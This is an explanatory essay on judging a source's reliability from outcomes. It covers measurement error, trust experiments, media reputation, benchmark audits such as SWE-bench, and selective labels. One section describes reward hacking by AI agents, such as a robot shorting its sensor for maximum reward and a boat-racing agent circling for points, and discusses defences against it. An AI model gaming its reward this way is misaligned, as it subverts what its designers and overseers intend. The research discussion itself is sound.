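Outcomes give the learner true values to compare with the teacher's predictions. Suppose the teacher predicts the melting points of 100 compounds and the learner measures them. The predictions are 4°C too high on average, and the errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10°C. The average of 100 such errors has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1°C, so chance is unlikely to explain the 4°C. The learner can subtract 4°C from the teacher's future predictions for similar compounds.

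The remaining variation may be noise, or the teacher may make the same error each time it considers a particular compound. To find out, the learner can ask for every prediction twice, on separate occasions. Suppose the differences between the paired predictions have a variance of 72. Each difference includes the noise from two predictions, so the noise in one prediction has a variance of 36. The errors had a total variance of 10² = 100, so the recurring errors have a variance of 64.

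| Part of the error | Typical size | Contribution to the average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Offset shared by all compounds | 4°C | 16 |
| Errors that recur on particular compounds | 8°C | 64 |
| Noise | 6°C | 36 |
| All three | 10.8°C | 116 |

Asking the teacher many times and averaging its answers would remove at most the 36. The learner should also score the teacher separately on each kind of compound, because a teacher who is 8°C too high on metals and 8°C too low on salts can have an average error of zero.

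Probability forecasts need repeated scoring even more, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Among 100 events that a forecaster considers 70% likely, about 70 should happen. If only 50 do, the shortfall is more than four times the standard error of 4.6 points, so the forecaster is probably overconfident. This assumes that the events are independent. If all 100 forecasts depend on one election, a single surprise could make most of them wrong.

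### What an outcome takes for granted

The melting-point calculation assumes that the learner's thermometer is accurate. If it reads 4°C too low, an accurate teacher will appear to predict 4°C too high. Impure samples can have a similar effect, because impurities usually lower a melting point. The difference between prediction and measurement doesn't show the learner which of the two is wrong.

A random error in a measurement also looks like a recurring error by the teacher, because the learner compares both of the teacher's predictions for a compound with the same measurement. If the thermometer's random errors have a standard deviation of 3°C, their variance accounts for 9 of the 64 in the table.

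An outcome therefore tests a claim only together with assumptions about how the outcome was produced and observed. The learner can often test these assumptions separately, such as by checking the thermometer in melting ice or buying a purer sample. These tests also rely on assumptions, but a mistake in the teacher's chemistry is unlikely to affect all of them in the same way.

### How well do people learn from outcomes?

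In the news-station experiment by Schulz and colleagues, participants used the endorsements of a station's five experts to judge which of two policies was better. Each participant saw four stations, for 28 rounds each, and was not told how reliable any of them was. After each round, 123 people saw which policy was really better. Another 111 received noisy feedback, the endorsements of a separate council of five experts. The researchers told them that each council member was right 75% of the time.

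| Station | Chance that an expert endorses the better policy | Average response after clear feedback | Average response after noisy feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | Followed its advice | Followed it less strongly |
| Random | 50% | Gave it slight weight | Gave it some weight |
| Opposite | 25% | Reversed its advice | Reversed it weakly |
| Blue-biased | 90% if blue is better, 50% if green is | Allowed for some of the bias | Showed no clear allowance for the bias |

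The blue-biased station was the hardest because participants had to learn two error rates instead of one. As in the earlier example, three blue endorsements out of five from this station make green more likely. After clear feedback, participants on average treated such a report as almost neutral, and most showed little sign of noticing the bias.

The researchers measured how strongly each person's confidence in blue rose with the number of blue endorsements. The correlation between people and a Bayesian model on this measure was 0.92 with clear feedback and 0.80 with noisy feedback. For how far people corrected for a station's lean towards one colour, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.17.

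The researchers adjusted nine parameters, including initial trust and forgetting, to fit each person, so these figures don't show that people learned as well as possible. An ideal Bayesian learner without these adjustments was more accurate than the participants in both versions. It also lost little accuracy when the feedback was noisy. One reason is that most of the council endorses the better policy in about 90% of rounds, so experts from the helpful, random and opposite stations agree with the council's majority about 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, respectively. These rates are still easy to tell apart.

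Participants seem to have started with an orientation assumption. According to the fitted model, they initially expected an expert to endorse the better policy about 60% of the time in the clear version and 68% in the noisy one. When feedback was noisy, this assumption led them to do worse than chance with the opposite station for the first half of the rounds. When feedback was clear, they began at chance and ended up almost as accurate with it as with the helpful station.

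Participants went without feedback only in six test rounds at the end of each block, so the experiment doesn't show how people learn when they never receive any. Without feedback, even an ideal learner could use the agreement among a station's experts only to infer how informative they were. The learner would need feedback or an assumption to tell the helpful station from the opposite one, because the two are mirror images.

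### Does later evidence keep sources honest?

Outcomes can also change what a source reports. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news firms whose Bayesian readers trust a source more when it reports what they expect. These firms can improve their reputations by slanting reports towards what readers already believe. The model predicts less bias when readers receive independent evidence about the truth.

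A simplified example shows why. Readers think there is a 70% chance that a minister is innocent. They also think a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent newspaper always finds the truth, while an ordinary one finds it 80% of the time. Readers expect the newspaper to report honestly whatever it finds. Suppose the newspaper is ordinary and its evidence points to guilt, so the minister is 63% likely to be guilty. The table shows the probability readers will then assign to the newspaper being excellent.

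| Report | If the truth stays hidden | On average, if the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|
| "Innocent", as readers expect | 53% | 20% |
| "Guilty", as the evidence suggests | 44% | 35% |

The newspaper gains by reporting what readers expect if the truth stays hidden, but if the truth comes out, a mistake proves that the newspaper is not excellent. With these figures, following its evidence is better for its reputation if the chance that the truth will come out is above about 38%.

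A teacher that wants to seem reliable may therefore be more honest about questions whose answers will soon become known.

### Rewards from a faulty channel

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. The reward is not direct evidence from the world, because it reaches the agent through a sensor, a program or a person, and any of these can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

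The paper proves that if corruption can take any form, the agent can't learn the true reward. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any world that fits the observed rewards, there is another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same thing. Over *t* steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so any strategy that does well in one does badly in the other. It follows that, whatever the agent does, its worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this result to human preferences.

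Knowing that corruption is rare may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states, or situations, have corrupt rewards. With 100 states, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can still lose 0.99 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. It settles on the state that looks best and cannot discover that that state's reward is corrupt.

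The underlying problem is that the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the robot's sensor, the robot never gets a reading of the shower from a working sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a person could occasionally give the robot a careful evaluation of the shower while the robot is in the kitchen.

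Suppose there are two rooms, a kitchen and a hallway, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The robot's sensor is faulty in at most one of them, and its readings are 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the hallway.

| Where the robot receives the readings | True rewards that remain possible (kitchen, hallway) |
|---|---|
| Each room's reading only in that room | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms' readings in both rooms | (0, 1) |

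In the bottom row, the readings could be wrong only if the sensor were faulty in both rooms, which the robot has ruled out. More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2*q* states and taking the majority. With up to three corrupt states, readings from seven states are enough, because at least four will be correct. A single reading from a state known to be safe would also be enough.

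This method assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a reading, which is plausible for a faulty sensor. But a supervisor who wrongly believes that the hallway is clean will give the same wrong evaluation wherever the robot is. Everitt and colleagues note that without limits on corruption, even an agent with decoupled feedback can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

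### When the test is wrong

Someone has to decide what counts as success even when the evidence comes from running a computer program, which seems to give an especially clear outcome. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. An AI model is given a description of a problem and changes the code. It succeeds only if the new code passes every test in a set hidden from it. OpenAI released the tasks in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidates, three to a task.

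OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports that many of the tests were still faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

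| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that it doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

OpenAI chose tasks for the audit that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 were faulty. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 had flaws. It was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, since a model would tend to pass those tests.

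Repeated failure by a strong solver is a good reason to examine a test. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass. If a weak model solves 30% of the sound tasks, faulty tests account for 14% of its failures. If a strong model solves 90% of the sound tasks, faulty tests account for 53% of its failures. But failure alone doesn't show whether a particular task has a faulty test or is just difficult.

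To decide that, the reviewers needed evidence about what each test required. In one task, the tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a program that solved the problem without using that name would fail with an import error. In another, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, while the tests also covered two others. Anyone can compare the description with the tests in these cases, which is useful because developers use the benchmark to rate OpenAI's models, giving OpenAI an interest in the result. Running a known correct solution on different computers can also reveal tests that fail because of the operating system or software version.

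Successes can mislead as well, because passing a test is weaker evidence of skill if the solver may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, apparently because these were in their training data.

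OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the tasks' instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249 as broken.

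This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the process using AI agents. The reviewers' judgements are also signals and have their own error rates.

### Late, rare and missing outcomes

Some outcomes come too late to help. A forecast about the climate in 2100 may be testable eventually, but people have to act on it before then. A learner can score the same forecaster's short-term predictions, but it must then assume that skill at these carries over to long-term ones.

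Evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of 100 years without a disaster is 37% if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is right. A century without a disaster would therefore make the lower estimate only about 2.5 times more credible relative to the higher one.

Other questions have no observable outcome. If a government adopts one policy, nobody will see what would have happened under the alternative. At best, researchers can estimate that outcome from similar places or periods, using assumptions about what makes them comparable.

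Many questions about value are also of this kind. Measurements may show that a new road saves each commuter ten minutes a day and destroys a wood, but not whether the time is worth more than the wood. Outcomes can correct factual mistakes behind a value judgement, such as an exaggerated estimate of the time saved, but two teachers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether to build the road. People's choices are another source of evidence, but it is hard to separate what people want from how well they choose.

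This also limits what a reward signal can show. In the boat-racing game, the score correctly recorded how many targets the agent had hit. The mistake was treating that score as a measure of what the designers wanted, and counting the targets more accurately wouldn't have revealed it.

### When the teacher controls the outcomes

A teacher's decisions can determine which outcomes the learner sees. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, for example, we never find out whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample.

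Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, expecting them to return, and jails the other 400, expecting them not to. If 540 of the 600 return, the judge was right about those 540 and wrong about 60. The record doesn't show how many of the 400 would have returned. As with the statements the laboratory couldn't test, this leaves a wide range for the judge's overall accuracy, from 54% to 94%. The learner would see that the judge sometimes releases people who don't return, but would never see when the judge jails people who would have returned.

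De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard methods for correcting unrepresentative samples often fail in such cases, even when the data include every relevant factor. A common method gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. But if the judge jails everyone with a certain type of record, no released defendant has that type of record. A more lenient judge who hears similar cases could supply some of the missing outcomes.

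The teacher may also report the outcomes. If a forecaster announces which of its forecasts came true, those announcements are more signals from the same source, like the readings on Roxanne's fuel gauge. A separate reporter is better, but the learner still needs to know how reliable that reporter is.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, studied how people learn from reported outcomes when they know how often each reporter lies. In the main experiment, 204 participants repeatedly chose between pairs of slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw the payouts, but one of three computer agents told them whether they had won. The researchers had told participants that one agent always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one 50% of the time.

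| Agent tells the truth | Wins it reports on the better machine | Wins it reports on the worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 75% | 25% |
| 75% of the time | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

The agent that is truthful 75% of the time halves the visible difference between the machines, so a learner needs about five times as many reports to tell them apart equally well. The agent that is truthful half the time provides no information, however many reports it gives.

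Before the experiments began, Vidal-Perez and colleagues told participants how reliable each agent was and tested them on it. Participants learned more from the more truthful agents, but in one of the two experiments they also changed their choices in response to the agent whose reports were no better than chance. In both, they learned more from a trustworthy report when it followed an untrustworthy one. They made these errors even though they didn't have to work out whom to trust.
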